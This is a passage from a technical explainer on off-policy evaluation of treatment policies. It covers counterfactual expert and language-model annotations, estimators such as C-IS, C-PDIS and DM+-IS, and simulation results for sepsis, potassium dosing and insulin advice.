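For any action the policy might take in a state, either doctors sometimes took that action in that state or an expert has annotated it there. Analysts can therefore evaluate a policy that recommends a drug the hospital has never prescribed, as long as experts are willing to say what the drug would do.

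If some actions still have no support, C-IS scores them as zero, just as ordinary importance sampling does. With correct annotations, the resulting bias is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{a:\;\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)=0}\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\bar R(s,a)\Big]$$

Adding annotations leaves fewer actions in the sum, but Tang and Wiens could prove a guaranteed improvement only for rewards that are never negative. Suppose a policy splits its choices evenly between two actions that doctors never take, one worth +1 and the other −1. Ordinary importance sampling counts both as zero, so its estimate happens to match the true value of 0. If experts correctly annotate only the good action, the estimate rises to 0.5. In sepsis work, a death usually carries a negative reward, so experts who annotate promising treatments and skip dangerous ones could make a policy look better than it is.

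Mistaken annotations cause a different bias. When support holds, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\delta(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a)\Big],\qquad \delta(s,a)=1-\frac{\bar W(a\mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the annotators' average error and $\delta$ is the share of the information about an action that comes from annotations. Errors about actions the policy never takes do no harm.

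The share $\delta$ can be much larger than the weight on the annotations. In the potassium example, doctors gave the high dose to 50 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom recovered, and the target policy gives it to everyone. Equal weights split each record evenly between its real outcome and its annotation, but only 50 records contain a real outcome for the high dose. The other 950 contribute an expert's guess, so $\delta$ is 0.95. If the experts think that 70% of patients would recover on the high dose when the true figure is 80%, the estimate is (40 + 950 × 0.70)/1,000 = 0.705, which is almost the same as the experts' figure.

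The analysts could rely less on the experts by giving each annotation only about 5% of its record's weight and leaving the weight of the high-dose records undivided. Real outcomes would then supply about half of the information on the high dose. The standard error would rise to about 6 percentage points, roughly what the 50 real outcomes alone would give.

### Why equal weights reduce the variance

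For ordinary importance sampling with full support, the variance from a single record has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_s\big[V^{\pi_e}(s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[\rho\,\bar R(s,a)\big]\Big]+\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[\rho^2\sigma^2(s,a)\big]$$

They come from chance in which patients arrive, in which actions the doctors take and in how patients respond. Here $V^{\pi_e}(s)$ is the policy's value starting from state $s$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward. With equal weights and a full set of annotations, the middle part disappears, because every record now has information about every action. The last part shrinks by a factor of $\pi_b$:

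$$\operatorname{Var}_s\big[V^{\pi_e}(s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\rho^2\sigma^2(s,a)\big]$$

In the potassium example, where all patients are alike, the reduction is dramatic.

| Source of variance, per record | Importance sampling | Equal weights with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients arrive | 0 | 0 |
| Which doses the doctors chose | 12.16 | 0 |
| Which patients recovered | 3.20 | 0.16 |
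| Standard error with 1,000 records | 12.4 points | 1.3 points |

Most of the variance in ordinary importance sampling here comes from chance variation in how many patients get the high dose. Weighted importance sampling already removes most of that variance, so its standard error is nearly 6 points rather than 12.

The result assumes that the annotations are right on average, vary exactly as much as real outcomes, and cover every untaken action. If some are missing, the weights differ from record to record, which adds variance, in some cases enough to make C-IS noisier than ordinary importance sampling. Tang and Wiens suggest filling gaps with the average of the available annotations for the same state and action, which reduced the variance in their tests.

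The formula also treats each annotation as an independent draw. An expert who underestimates the high dose will probably do so in all 950 annotations. The potassium estimate would then be 0.705 with a standard error of about 0.015, and the confidence interval would exclude the true value of 0.80. More annotations from the same expert would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Tang and Wiens first tested the method on simple two-state problems with 1,000 records and correct simulated annotations. When the logged policy never took an action that the target policy took half the time, ordinary importance sampling underestimated the target policy's value by 0.5, and equal weights removed the bias. When the log covered both actions, ordinary importance sampling was already unbiased. Its RMSE was 1.6 for a policy that always took one of the two actions. Equal weights reduced this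 to 0.7, while adding the annotations as new records raised it to 1.8.

### Treatments with many decisions

The version for longer treatments, *counterfactual-augmented per-decision importance sampling* (C-PDIS), works backwards through a patient's record. Let $v_0=0$ be the value after the last step. Then, for $t=T,T-1,\dots,1$,

$$v_{T-t+1}=w_t^{a_t}\rho_t^{a_t}\big(r_t+\gamma v_{T-t}\big)+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_t}w_t^{\tilde a}\rho_t^{\tilde a}g_t^{\tilde a}$$

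where each $\rho_t$ again has the augmented behaviour policy in its denominator. The patient's score is $v_T$, and the estimate is the average score. At each step, the calculation treats the rest of the stay as a single decision. The real branch leads to the reward plus the value already calculated for the next step, and each annotated branch leads to the expert's forecast. If the forecasts are right on average and the weaker support condition holds at every step, the final estimate has no bias.

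With equal weights, the recursion becomes

$$v_{T-t+1}=\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\big(r_t+\gamma v_{T-t}\big)+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_t}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s_t)\,g_t^{\tilde a}$$

When a policy chooses a single action in each state, as many do, the patient's real rewards count as long as the doctors did what the policy would have done. At the first disagreement, the expert's forecast replaces everything that happened afterwards.

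Suppose a patient was in hospital for three hours and the only reward is 1 for survival. In the first hour, the doctors waited, and the policy would have waited too. In the second, they waited again, but the policy would have started vasopressin. An expert estimates that the chance of survival would then have been 0.6. The doctors started the drug in the third hour and the patient died. The patient's score is still 0.6, because the death came after a decision the policy would not have made.

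The method avoids the long products of ratios that make ordinary estimates useless over many decisions. Every patient contributes to the estimate, even if the doctor and the policy disagree early. But more of the estimate comes from forecasts as treatment gets longer. If doctors have a 90% chance of agreeing with a policy at each decision, the first disagreement comes on average at the tenth decision, and almost no patient gets through 120 decisions without one. In a study that rewards only survival at the end, practically every score would be a forecast, and the log would contribute little besides the patients whose outcomes are being forecast.

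The same property greatly reduces the number of annotations needed. Annotating every untaken action at every step would take up to about 433,000 annotations for the 3,608 patients in the vasopressin training data. To evaluate one policy that chooses a single action at each step, the equal-weight formula uses at most one annotation per patient, at the first step where the policy disagrees with the logged action. Another policy may first disagree at a different step, so comparing many policies takes many more annotations.

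### The sepsis simulator

Tang and Wiens tested C-PDIS on a simple sepsis simulator. Each of its 1,440 states records whether the patient has diabetes, along with four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. The only decision is whether to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is +1 if the patient goes home, which happens once all the vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and −1 if the patient dies, which happens when three or more vital signs are abnormal. If neither happens within 20 steps, the simulation ends with a reward of 0.

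The researchers generated 50 data sets of 1,000 patients each. The program in the doctors' role followed the best possible policy but had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. They estimated the values of 26 target policies: the best one and 25 others that made the wrong choice in 50 to 400 of the states. About half were better than the simulated doctors. A computer generated all the annotations from the simulator's true values, and no clinician took part.

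| Estimator | RMSE | Rank correlation | Worse policies judged better | Better policies judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations (two versions combined) | 0.113 | 0.596 | 34% | 16% |
| No annotations, ordinary version | 0.079 | 0.868 | 6% | 30% |
| No annotations, weighted version | 0.136 | 0.523 | 61% | 2% |
| Annotations added as new records | 0.128 | 0.089 | 12% | 78% |
| C-PDIS, ideal annotations | 0.013 | 0.995 | 5% | 4% |
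| C-PDIS, annotators assume current practice continues | 0.070 | 0.961 | 22% | 8% |
| The same, after correction | 0.028 | 0.979 | 4% | 14% |

The rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put the 26 policies in the correct order and about 0 if the order is random. "Better" and "worse" are relative to the simulated doctors. Adding the annotations as new records left the ranking close to random, although every annotation was correct. Tang and Wiens also tried dividing weights across whole trajectories instead of at each decision. This keeps the right mix of patients at the start but distorts it later. The RMSE with this method was 0.097.

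The result for ideal annotations mainly confirms that the arithmetic works. An ideal annotation at a patient's first decision is the true value of taking that action and then following the policy, so the annotators supply much of what the evaluation is meant to estimate. Tang and Wiens note that evaluation would become trivial with unlimited annotations of this kind for every starting state.

Annotations that assume current practice continues are closer to what clinicians could provide, but their benefit is less clear. The figure of 0.113 for the method without annotations combines an ordinary and a weighted version. Compared with the ordinary version alone, the annotations reduced the RMSE only from 0.079 to 0.070. They improved the ranking, but they also made it more common to judge a worse policy better than the doctors, which is the more dangerous mistake. The ordinary version did this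 for 6% of the worse policies, against 22% with annotations, though this figure varied widely between data sets. This is probably because these annotations assume that the doctors take over again after the policy's first departure from practice, so a bad policy gets credit for the later decisions of the simulated doctors, who were very good.

The correction is meant to remove this credit. The researchers fit a model of how patients change from state to state, use it to estimate the future reward under both the doctors and the policy, and subtract the difference from the annotation. If an expert predicts 0.6 assuming the doctors are in charge afterwards, and the model estimates a future reward of 0.5 under the doctors and 0.3 under the policy, the corrected annotation is 0.4. In the simulator, this reduced the RMSE to 0.028 and the share of worse policies mistakenly judged better to 4%.

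The correction needs records of other times the untaken action was chosen in the same state. Where there are none, Tang and Wiens recommend using the annotation as it is. The simulated doctors' random choices gave each option about a 5% chance at every step, so most of the common states had some records of both. A hospital that has never used a drug would have no data to fit the model to, so it would have to accept uncorrected forecasts in the cases where it most needs experts.

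Random error did much less damage than this systematic error. Tang and Wiens report an RMSE of 0.029 with noisy annotations and 0.067 when some were missing. With a full set of annotations, the estimates were better than those made without any, even when the added noise had a standard deviation of 1 on a scale from −1 to +1. But when the experts had annotated only 10% of the untaken actions, high noise made the estimates worse than those made without annotations. The noise in these tests was independent from one annotation to the next, so it averaged out with enough annotations, but an error shared by all the annotators would not.

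### What real experts have been asked

Tang and Wiens did not recruit annotators because they wanted to understand the method before using clinicians' time. They call experiments with real experts the necessary next step, and suggest testing whether accuracy depends on how far ahead the annotator has to look, how unpredictable the outcome is and how often doctors take the action.

Later work on estimators has not filled this gap. Mandyam and colleagues, *APRIL* (2025), and *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) all used annotations from simulations or language models.

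The closest evidence comes from a study of cardiac arrest that did not involve reinforcement learning. Many patients whose hearts have been restarted remain in a coma. If doctors expect a poor outcome, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have recovered. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025) reports on 2,391 such patients, 1,431 of whom died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Thirty-eight international experts independently reviewed these deaths, and for 913 patients (63.8%) at least some of them believed there had been a chance of recovery.

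In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each expert read a summary of a patient's case with identifying details removed, and estimated the probability that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued. The experts chose from seven categories, each with a description and a range of probabilities, from no chance of recovery to more likely than not. Each patient received three to five assessments.

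This is a real counterfactual annotation, and a fairly easy one. The experts had to look ahead to the end of the hospital stay, but because the alternative was to continue with familiar care, they didn't have to imagine later decisions under an unfamiliar policy. It resembles the simulator question that assumes current practice resumes.

Even so, the experts often disagreed. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* reports that all of a patient's reviewers put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 227 cases (15.9%), and that they disagreed about whether it reached 1% in 686 cases (47.9%). In the remaining 518 cases, they must have agreed that it was under 1%. The share of patients who died but were judged to have at least a 1% chance was 16% using each patient's most pessimistic reviewer and 64% using the most optimistic. An evaluation with only one expert per case could produce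 any figure in that range, and its result would not show how much depended on the choice of expert.

Experts may disagree in this way even if they judge well. Shen and colleagues point out that the disagreement may reflect genuine uncertainty about something nobody can observe, so they treat the assessments as beliefs rather than true outcomes. Experts could also agree and still be wrong. When doctors expect a patient to do badly and withdraw treatment, the patient's death appears to confirm the expectation. Experts who learned from such cases may share the pessimism of the doctors they are reviewing, and their annotations could carry the bias in the records into a test that was meant to go beyond those records.

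Shen and colleagues used the assessments to study computer models that predict recovery. Their data included 1,429 patients with expert assessments and 1,068 whose outcomes were known. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the others. Success on the recorded outcomes was therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle the missing ones. Off-policy evaluation has the same problem with untaken actions.

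They also built a model that could be tuned to agree more or less closely with the experts. Closer agreement generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The experts may have been wrong, or the patients who lost life support may have differed from the rest in ways the model could not represent. It is impossible to tell which from the data, because the outcomes needed to check never occurred.

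A clinical trial can be used to check such judgments, at least on average. In the vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho, clinicians could read the charts of patients assigned to the later start, without seeing how they did, and estimate each one's chance of dying if the drug had started early. The death rate among patients who did start early would show whether the average estimate was about right, because the trial's design should make the two groups similar. With roughly 1,025 patients per group and a death rate near 33%, the margin of error on that rate would be about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal whether the annotators as a group were badly mistaken, but not whether they could detect the benefit that earlier trials of the drug suggest, which is only about 1.6 points.

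## When the judgments are wrong, costly or made by a machine

Few hospitals will have a trial to check their annotators against, so analysts usually won't know how accurate the annotations are. C-IS offers little protection if they are wrong. In the potassium example, its estimate almost matched the experts' mistaken figure. Mandyam and colleagues developed CANDOR, a family of estimators intended to use annotations without inheriting their errors. It builds on the doubly robust estimator and covers treatments with a single decision.

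### Three places to put an annotation

A doubly robust estimate adds a correction from real outcomes to a reward model's prediction. Analysts can use annotations to fit the reward model, to calculate the correction, or for both. Mandyam and colleagues call C-IS "IS+", and they put a plus sign on each part that uses annotations:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}^+\text{-IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e)+\rho_i\big(r_i-\hat R^+(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

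$$\hat V_{\text{DM-IS}^+}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat R(s_i,\pi_e)+\sum_{a}w_i^a\rho^+(a\mid s_i)\big(c_i^a-\hat R(s_i,a)\big)\Big]$$

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}^+\text{-IS}^+}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e)+\sum_{a}w_i^a\rho^+(a\mid s_i)\big(c_i^a-\hat R^+(s_i,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat R$ is a reward model fitted to real outcomes alone, and $\hat R^+$ is one fitted to both real outcomes and annotations. The value $c_i^a$ is the real reward if patient $i$ received action $a$, and the annotation otherwise. The weights $w$ and ratios $\rho^+$ are the same as in C-IS.

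In the potassium example, the analysts have 50 real outcomes for the high dose, averaging 0.80, and 950 annotations, averaging 0.70. A model fitted only to the real outcomes predicts 0.80, and adding the annotations lowers the prediction to 0.705.

| Estimator | Model's prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM+-IS | 0.705 | +0.095 | 0.80 |
| DM-IS+ | 0.80 | −0.095 | 0.705 |
| DM+-IS+ | 0.705 | 0 | 0.705 |

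DM-IS+ starts with the right estimate, but its correction term makes the estimate wrong because 950 of the 1,000 values in that term are the experts' guesses. With equal weights and a full set of annotations, the reward model cancels out of both DM-IS+ and DM+-IS+, leaving exactly the C-IS estimate.

DM+-IS gets the right answer because the reward model cancels out in a different way. Averaged over the doctors' choices, the weighted prediction equals the unweighted prediction for the target policy:

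$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[\rho\,\hat R^+(s,a)\big]=\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\,\hat R^+(s,a)=\hat R^+(s,\pi_e)$$

On average, the estimator therefore subtracts whatever the model added, leaving only the weighted real outcomes, however biased the annotators were. PERRY, a later method, also uses real outcomes to correct invented ones, but it corrects whole simulated courses of treatment.

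The proof requires that the log has support for the target policy, that the analysts know the doctors' action probabilities, and that they fit the reward model to different patients from those they use for the estimate. The second condition is the hardest to meet in a hospital. As with the ordinary doubly robust estimator, errors in the reward model cause bias only when the weights are wrong too, so bad annotations can still bias the estimate if the analysts get the doctors' probabilities wrong.

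### What the protection costs

The precision of DM+-IS still depends on how many people really received the treatment, which is 50 in the potassium example, and annotations don't count as extra patients. Its standard error is about 5.8 percentage points, and perfect annotations would reduce it only to 5.7. The standard error of C-IS is about 1.5 points.

So C-IS can still be the better choice if the experts are nearly right. With 1,000 records, it has the lower RMSE in this example as long as the experts' average error is under about 6 points. With 10,000 records, the limit falls to just under 2 points, because DM+-IS becomes more precise with more real outcomes while the experts' bias stays the same. To choose between the two by RMSE, analysts would need to know roughly how wrong the experts are.

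Mandyam and colleagues tested the estimators in simulations where they could set the annotators' errors. They began with a small problem with two kinds of patient and two actions, using 100 records and 100 perfect annotations. Adding the annotations to the log as new records and applying a doubly robust estimator gave an RMSE of 0.317, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary doubly robust estimator without annotations.

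They then used two larger simulators. The first, Heartsteps, imitates a phone app that decides whether to prompt people to be more active, and it rewards the app for the steps they take. It supplied 200 records and 200 annotations. The second was the sepsis simulator, reduced to a single choice among eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. It supplied 700 records, each with one annotation.

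Noise in the annotations barely affected any of the methods. Bias mattered much more. It raised the RMSE of every estimator that used annotations in its correction, including C-IS, while the RMSE of DM+-IS stayed nearly level. When the estimators also had a faulty reward model, DM+-IS did as well as the best alternative or better. In the sepsis simulator, the researchers even compared DM+-IS with a rival that had a correct reward model and used annotations only when they were perfect. The gap between the two estimates grew with the annotators' bias but remained small on a reward scale 5.2 points wide.

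In three of the sepsis test's six logs, the simulated doctors never used treatments that made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the target policy's choices, so the proof that DM+-IS is unbiased doesn't apply to those logs. The published results are averages over all six logs, so they don't show how much worse the estimates were for those three.

For a test on real patient data, the researchers took 652 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The patients had received potassium through a drip at one of five doses. The reward was 1 if a patient's potassium was in the normal range two hours later, and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy was the dosing of patients without kidney disease, and the target policy was the dosing of patients with kidney disease, who get smaller doses. OpenAI's language model o1 supplied the annotations.

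With 100 annotations, DM+-IS had the lowest RMSE and C-IS had the highest. More annotations improved DM+-IS at first, then made no difference. The direct method with annotations and no correction did almost as well as DM+-IS, so most of the benefit came from the better reward model.

C-IS came last even though o1's predictions mostly agreed with the measured potassium levels where the researchers could compare them. The yes-or-no reward may partly explain this. The normal range starts at 3.5, so predicting 3.6 for a patient whose level would have been 3.4 is a small error, but it changes the annotation from 0 to 1.

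### Support or trust

Analysts have to choose between relying on the log's coverage and relying on the annotators. The guarantee for DM+-IS holds however bad the annotations are, but only if doctors sometimes took each action the target policy might take. Tang and Wiens proved a guarantee for C-IS that also covers actions doctors never took, which requires the annotations to be right on average.

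The two estimators differ less where support is missing than their guarantees suggest. Suppose a policy gives half the patients the high potassium dose and the other half a new drug that the hospital has never used. Each treatment would help 80% of patients, but the experts estimate 70% for both. For the high dose, DM+-IS uses real outcomes to correct the reward model and arrives at 80%. For the new drug, there are no real outcomes, so the experts' 70% remains. The DM+-IS estimate for the whole policy is therefore 0.75, while the C-IS estimate is about 0.70 because it contains the experts' error for both treatments.

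If the policy gave every patient the new drug, both estimators would return 0.70, which is simply the experts' opinion. Xiang and colleagues point out that the variance of DM+-IS can still be finite here, so the result may look precise.

They distinguish this from a sampling accident, in which doctors do sometimes use a treatment but no patient in the data used to fit the reward model received it. The model's prediction for that treatment then relies only on the annotations, and buying more of them doesn't reduce the bias. But the treatment may still appear among the patients used for the estimate, so the correction can remove the error on average.

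Where doctors never used the treatment, there are no logged outcomes to check the judgment against. In the new-drug example, the log shows that the high dose helps 80% of patients, but it has no outcomes for the other half of the policy's choices. On that evidence alone, the policy's value could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. Reporting this range next to the estimate would let readers see how much the estimate depends on the experts.

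### Annotations from language models

A hospital can collect only as many annotations as its clinicians have time to provide. *APRIL* tests whether language models can supply them for two routine treatments, potassium and concentrated salt solution given through a drip. It uses MIMIC-IV records of 1,622 patients who received potassium and 1,187 who received salt solution, all outside intensive care.

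They asked the models to predict a patient's potassium or sodium level three hours after the drip finished, given a dose the patient had not received, rather than to judge whether the dose was good. Each prompt included the dose and described the patient's previous four hours, including laboratory results, vital signs, medicines and other illnesses. It also included advice from UpToDate, a clinical reference work, on which facts matter most. The model replied with a number and a justification.

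A fixed formula turned the number into an annotation. If the normal range runs from $a$ to $b$, the reward for a laboratory value $x$ is

$$R(x)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\big(\tfrac{x-a}{2.5}\big)^2\big) & x<a\\[2pt] 1 & a\le x\le b\\[2pt] \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\big(\tfrac{x-b}{2.5}\big)^2\big) & x>b\end{cases}$$

This makes prediction much easier, because the models only have to predict one laboratory value a few hours ahead, rather than survival. It also limits the method to rewards that follow from something a model can predict. For the vasopressin rule, a model would have to forecast each patient's blood-pressure drugs and survival hour by hour.

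The formula also affects how accurate the annotations must be. The normal range for potassium is 3.5 to 4.5, but a dangerously low level of 2.5 still earns a reward of 0.92, and a dangerously high level of 6.5 earns 0.73. A rough prediction of potassium therefore gives an annotation that is nearly right. The formula penalizes abnormal sodium much more heavily. The normal range is 135 to 145, and a level of 130 earns only 0.14.

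The researchers tested OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To measure accuracy, they asked each model to predict the patient's potassium or sodium level after the dose actually given, then checked whether the prediction fell in the right clinical category. The models' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so a hospital would probably get higher accuracy today.

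This check covers only recorded doses, and it did not reliably show which model's annotations were most useful. For sodium, o3-mini had the lowest F1 score in every patient group, yet its annotations were among the best for estimating a policy's value. A model's accuracy on the doses doctors chose may differ from its accuracy on the doses they avoided.

The researchers combined the annotations with the log using the direct method. They did not correct the result with weighted outcomes, because they had to estimate both policies from the records and wanted to avoid errors from badly estimated weights. The drawback is that any systematic error in the language model's predictions passes into the reward model and then into the estimate.

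They divided the patients in three ways, each time using one group as the log and the other to define the target policy. When women formed the log and men the target group, doses were so similar that the direct method was already accurate and annotations improved it little. Doses differed more when patients were split by kidney disease for potassium, or by cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) for sodium. They differed most when patients on low doses formed the log and patients on high doses formed the target group. Annotations then reduced the RMSE by as much as 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium.

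The improvement levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining two models didn't help much either. For potassium, averaging the predictions of o1 and o3-mini gave worse estimates than o1 alone, and pooling them nearly doubled the number of annotations without improving on the better model.

As a signal for when to stop, *APRIL* proposes the entropy of the doses in the combined data:

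$$H(A)=-\sum_a\hat p(a)\ln\hat p(a)$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of records and annotations that concern dose $a$. Entropy is highest when every dose is equally common, and it was near its maximum when the improvement stopped. It measures only coverage. A model that predicted every level wrongly would raise the entropy just as fast as one that was always right, so a high value can tell analysts that more annotations of the same kind are unlikely to help, but not that the ones they have are any good.

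### How the researchers got a "true" value

MIMIC-IV doesn't record what would have happened under a different dosing policy, so the researchers had to construct a value to compare their estimates with. In the dose split, they trained a program to imitate how doctors treated the high-dose patients. They then used those patients' average reward as the true value of the imitated policy.

That average depends on the patients as well as their treatment. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a given population would do if its treatment changed, but the reference value describes how a different population did. If high-dose patients started with lower potassium, as one would expect, they could end up with lower levels than the other group would have reached on the same doses. A correct estimate could then have a large RMSE, while an estimate with offsetting errors could be close to the reference.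 Mandyam and colleagues' test on patients with and without kidney disease has the same weakness, because kidney damage changes how the body handles potassium at any dose.

In *APRIL*, the 15 facts that describe each patient do not include the potassium or sodium level before treatment, but the prompts to the language models did. Without the starting level, a reward model can easily treat the reason a patient received a high dose as an effect of that dose. The annotations may have reduced the error partly by supplying the starting level. Adding it to the reward model might have achieved some of the same improvement without any annotations.

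The 83% and 49% figures are therefore good evidence that annotations moved the estimates towards the outcomes of the high-dose patients, but weaker evidence that the estimates became more accurate for the policy. A trial that assigned doses at random would provide a fairer reference, as would a hospital that changed its dosing rules while treating similar patients.

### Deciding which annotations to buy

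In October 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked which judgments a hospital with a fixed budget should buy when some annotators are careful and expensive and others are cheap and unreliable.

Their analysis assumes that the hospital uses DM+-IS. With support, the annotators' bias then adds to the variance of the estimate without shifting its average. Consider one treatment for one kind of patient, with $n_f$ real outcomes available for fitting the reward model and $n$ annotations. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the real rewards, $\varepsilon$ the annotators' bias and $\Delta$ their excess variance, meaning how much more their answers vary than real rewards do. Ignoring other treatments, the error that the annotations can affect is proportional to

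$$\left(\frac{n\varepsilon}{n_f+n}\right)^2+\eta\,\frac{n_f\sigma^2+n(\sigma^2+\Delta)}{(n_f+n)^2},\qquad \eta=1-\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

The left-hand term is the squared bias of the reward model, which grows as annotations outnumber real outcomes. The right-hand term is the model's variance, which usually shrinks as data accumulate. Comparing $n=1$ with $n=0$ shows that a first annotation does no harm if

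$$\varepsilon^2\le\eta\left(\frac{(n_f+1)\,\sigma^2}{n_f}-\Delta\right)$$

Suppose doctors give a treatment to 10% of such patients, the log has four real outcomes, the reward variance is 0.25 and the excess variance is 0.05. The limit on the squared bias is 0.9 × (1.25 × 0.25 − 0.05) = 0.236, so the annotators' bias can be as large as about 0.49, almost the reward's standard deviation of 0.5. An annotation this biased is tolerable because it is only one of five values in the reward model, and the real outcomes in the correction remove its bias on average.

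The threshold can't be used to predict how the next annotation will change the error. Xiang and colleagues show that the effect of buying more annotations follows one of four patterns, or regimes, depending on the annotators' bias and noise. The table shows these regimes for the same treatment, with the error before any annotations set at 100.

| Annotators | 1 annotation | 2 | 10 | 50 | Best choice |
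|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise, low bias (Δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1) | 84 | 73 | 42 | 24 | Buy as many as possible |
| Low noise, high bias (Δ = 0.05, ε = 0.3) | 90 | 89 | 114 | 146 | Buy two, then stop |
| High noise, low bias (Δ = 0.75, ε = 0.1) | 129 | 135 | 99 | 43 | Buy a large batch or none |
| High noise, high bias (Δ = 0.75, ε = 0.4) | 139 | 165 | 235 | 272 | Buy none |

Consistent annotators with a bias of 0.3 pass the threshold easily, but using ten of their annotations is worse than using none. When annotators are unbiased but erratic, the noise takes about ten annotations to average out, so a hospital that checked the result after one or two would give up too soon. This also explains how noise could seem harmless in the tests of CANDOR, where each simulator supplied hundreds of annotations.

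Spending a whole budget is harder than applying the rule to one treatment at a time, because annotators' opposite biases can cancel out and the biases for different treatments of the same kind of patient interact. In this case, that interaction would raise the limit for the first annotation from 0.49 to 0.51 if the other treatments had no bias overall. The researchers' algorithm starts with a spending plan and replaces the part of the error formula that links the treatments with a simpler upper bound. It then looks for a better plan under that bound and repeats the process, and no round can increase the error.

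They tested it on a simulated clinic with 100 kinds of patient and five treatments. They had 1,000 records for fitting the reward model and four annotators whose prices ranged from 1 to 20. With a budget of 10,000, the mean squared error fell by 20.58% compared with buying no annotations. A simple method that always buys the most helpful annotation next reduced it by 20.4%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding bad purchases rather than from the more elaborate search.

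The other test used 6.1 million records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor for schools. The task was to choose which of ten problem types to give a student. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted how long the student would take to respond, and a formula converted each prediction into a reward. The mean squared error fell by 10.77%. The prompts included eight real response times from similar students on similar problems, which nobody would have for an action missing from the log.

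These reductions are much smaller than those in *APRIL*, partly because they refer to the squared error. In RMSE, they are about 11% and 5.5%. DM+-IS also has less room for improvement, because annotation cannot reduce the part of its error that comes from chance in the real outcomes.

The headline figures apply only if the hospital already knows each annotator's bias and noise. When Xiang and colleagues estimated these from a pilot sample instead, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. But the pilot used 20 real outcomes for every combination of patient and treatment, including treatments that doctors rarely chose. That came to 10,000 outcomes in the simulated clinic, ten times as many as the reward model had to learn from. A hospital with that many real outcomes for its rare treatments could use them to evaluate the policy directly, and would need annotations much less.

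## Testing in simulators and learned models of the world

Researchers can use a simulator to calculate what an untaken action would have done, instead of asking a clinician or a language model. The simulator applies the policy's action to a model of the patient, robot or road, calculates the next state, and returns it to the policy, which then chooses its next action. The target policy makes every decision, including those after its first departure from usual practice. Tang and Wiens doubted that clinicians could forecast those later decisions.

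### How a simulated test runs

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to set insulin doses at mealtimes. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can make it dangerously low. A standard calculator works out a dose for the carbohydrate in the meal, adds a correction for the current glucose level, and subtracts insulin still active from the last dose. The policy can multiply each of the three parts by a number between 0.2 and 2.

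One simulated meal runs like this:

1. A virtual patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. The policy receives recent readings from a simulated glucose sensor, the size of the meal, the time, and the amount of insulin still active.
2. The standard calculation is 6 units for the meal, plus 2 for high glucose, minus 1 still active, which makes 7. The policy chooses multipliers of 1.1, 0.8 and 1, so its dose is 6.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 7.2 units.
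3. The simulator's equations carry the patient's glucose and insulin forward through the next few hours.
4. Each glucose reading earns a score, and the reward is their average. A reading between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre earns 0.5, one from there up to 300 loses 0.8, and one between 30 and 70 loses 1.5.
5. The patient arrives at the next meal in whatever state the last dose produced, and the policy decides again.

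After $M$ such runs, the estimate of the policy's value is a plain average:

$$\hat V_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t^{(m)},\qquad s_{t+1}\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Testing a policy in a simulator requires no importance weights, because the policy chooses all the actions. The difficulty is instead in getting $\hat P$, the simulator's rule for what happens next, right. A simulator will return a result for any action, including one that no doctor has tried, whether or not that result is trustworthy.

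Errors in $\hat P$ can build up in closed loop, since each simulated state is the starting point for the next. Suppose that at every step the simulator departs from what would really happen with probability at most $\epsilon$, and that the only reward comes at the end, on a scale of width $\Delta$. A run stays correct for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^T$, so

$$\big|\hat V_{\text{sim}}-V\big|\le\Delta\,\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big]$$

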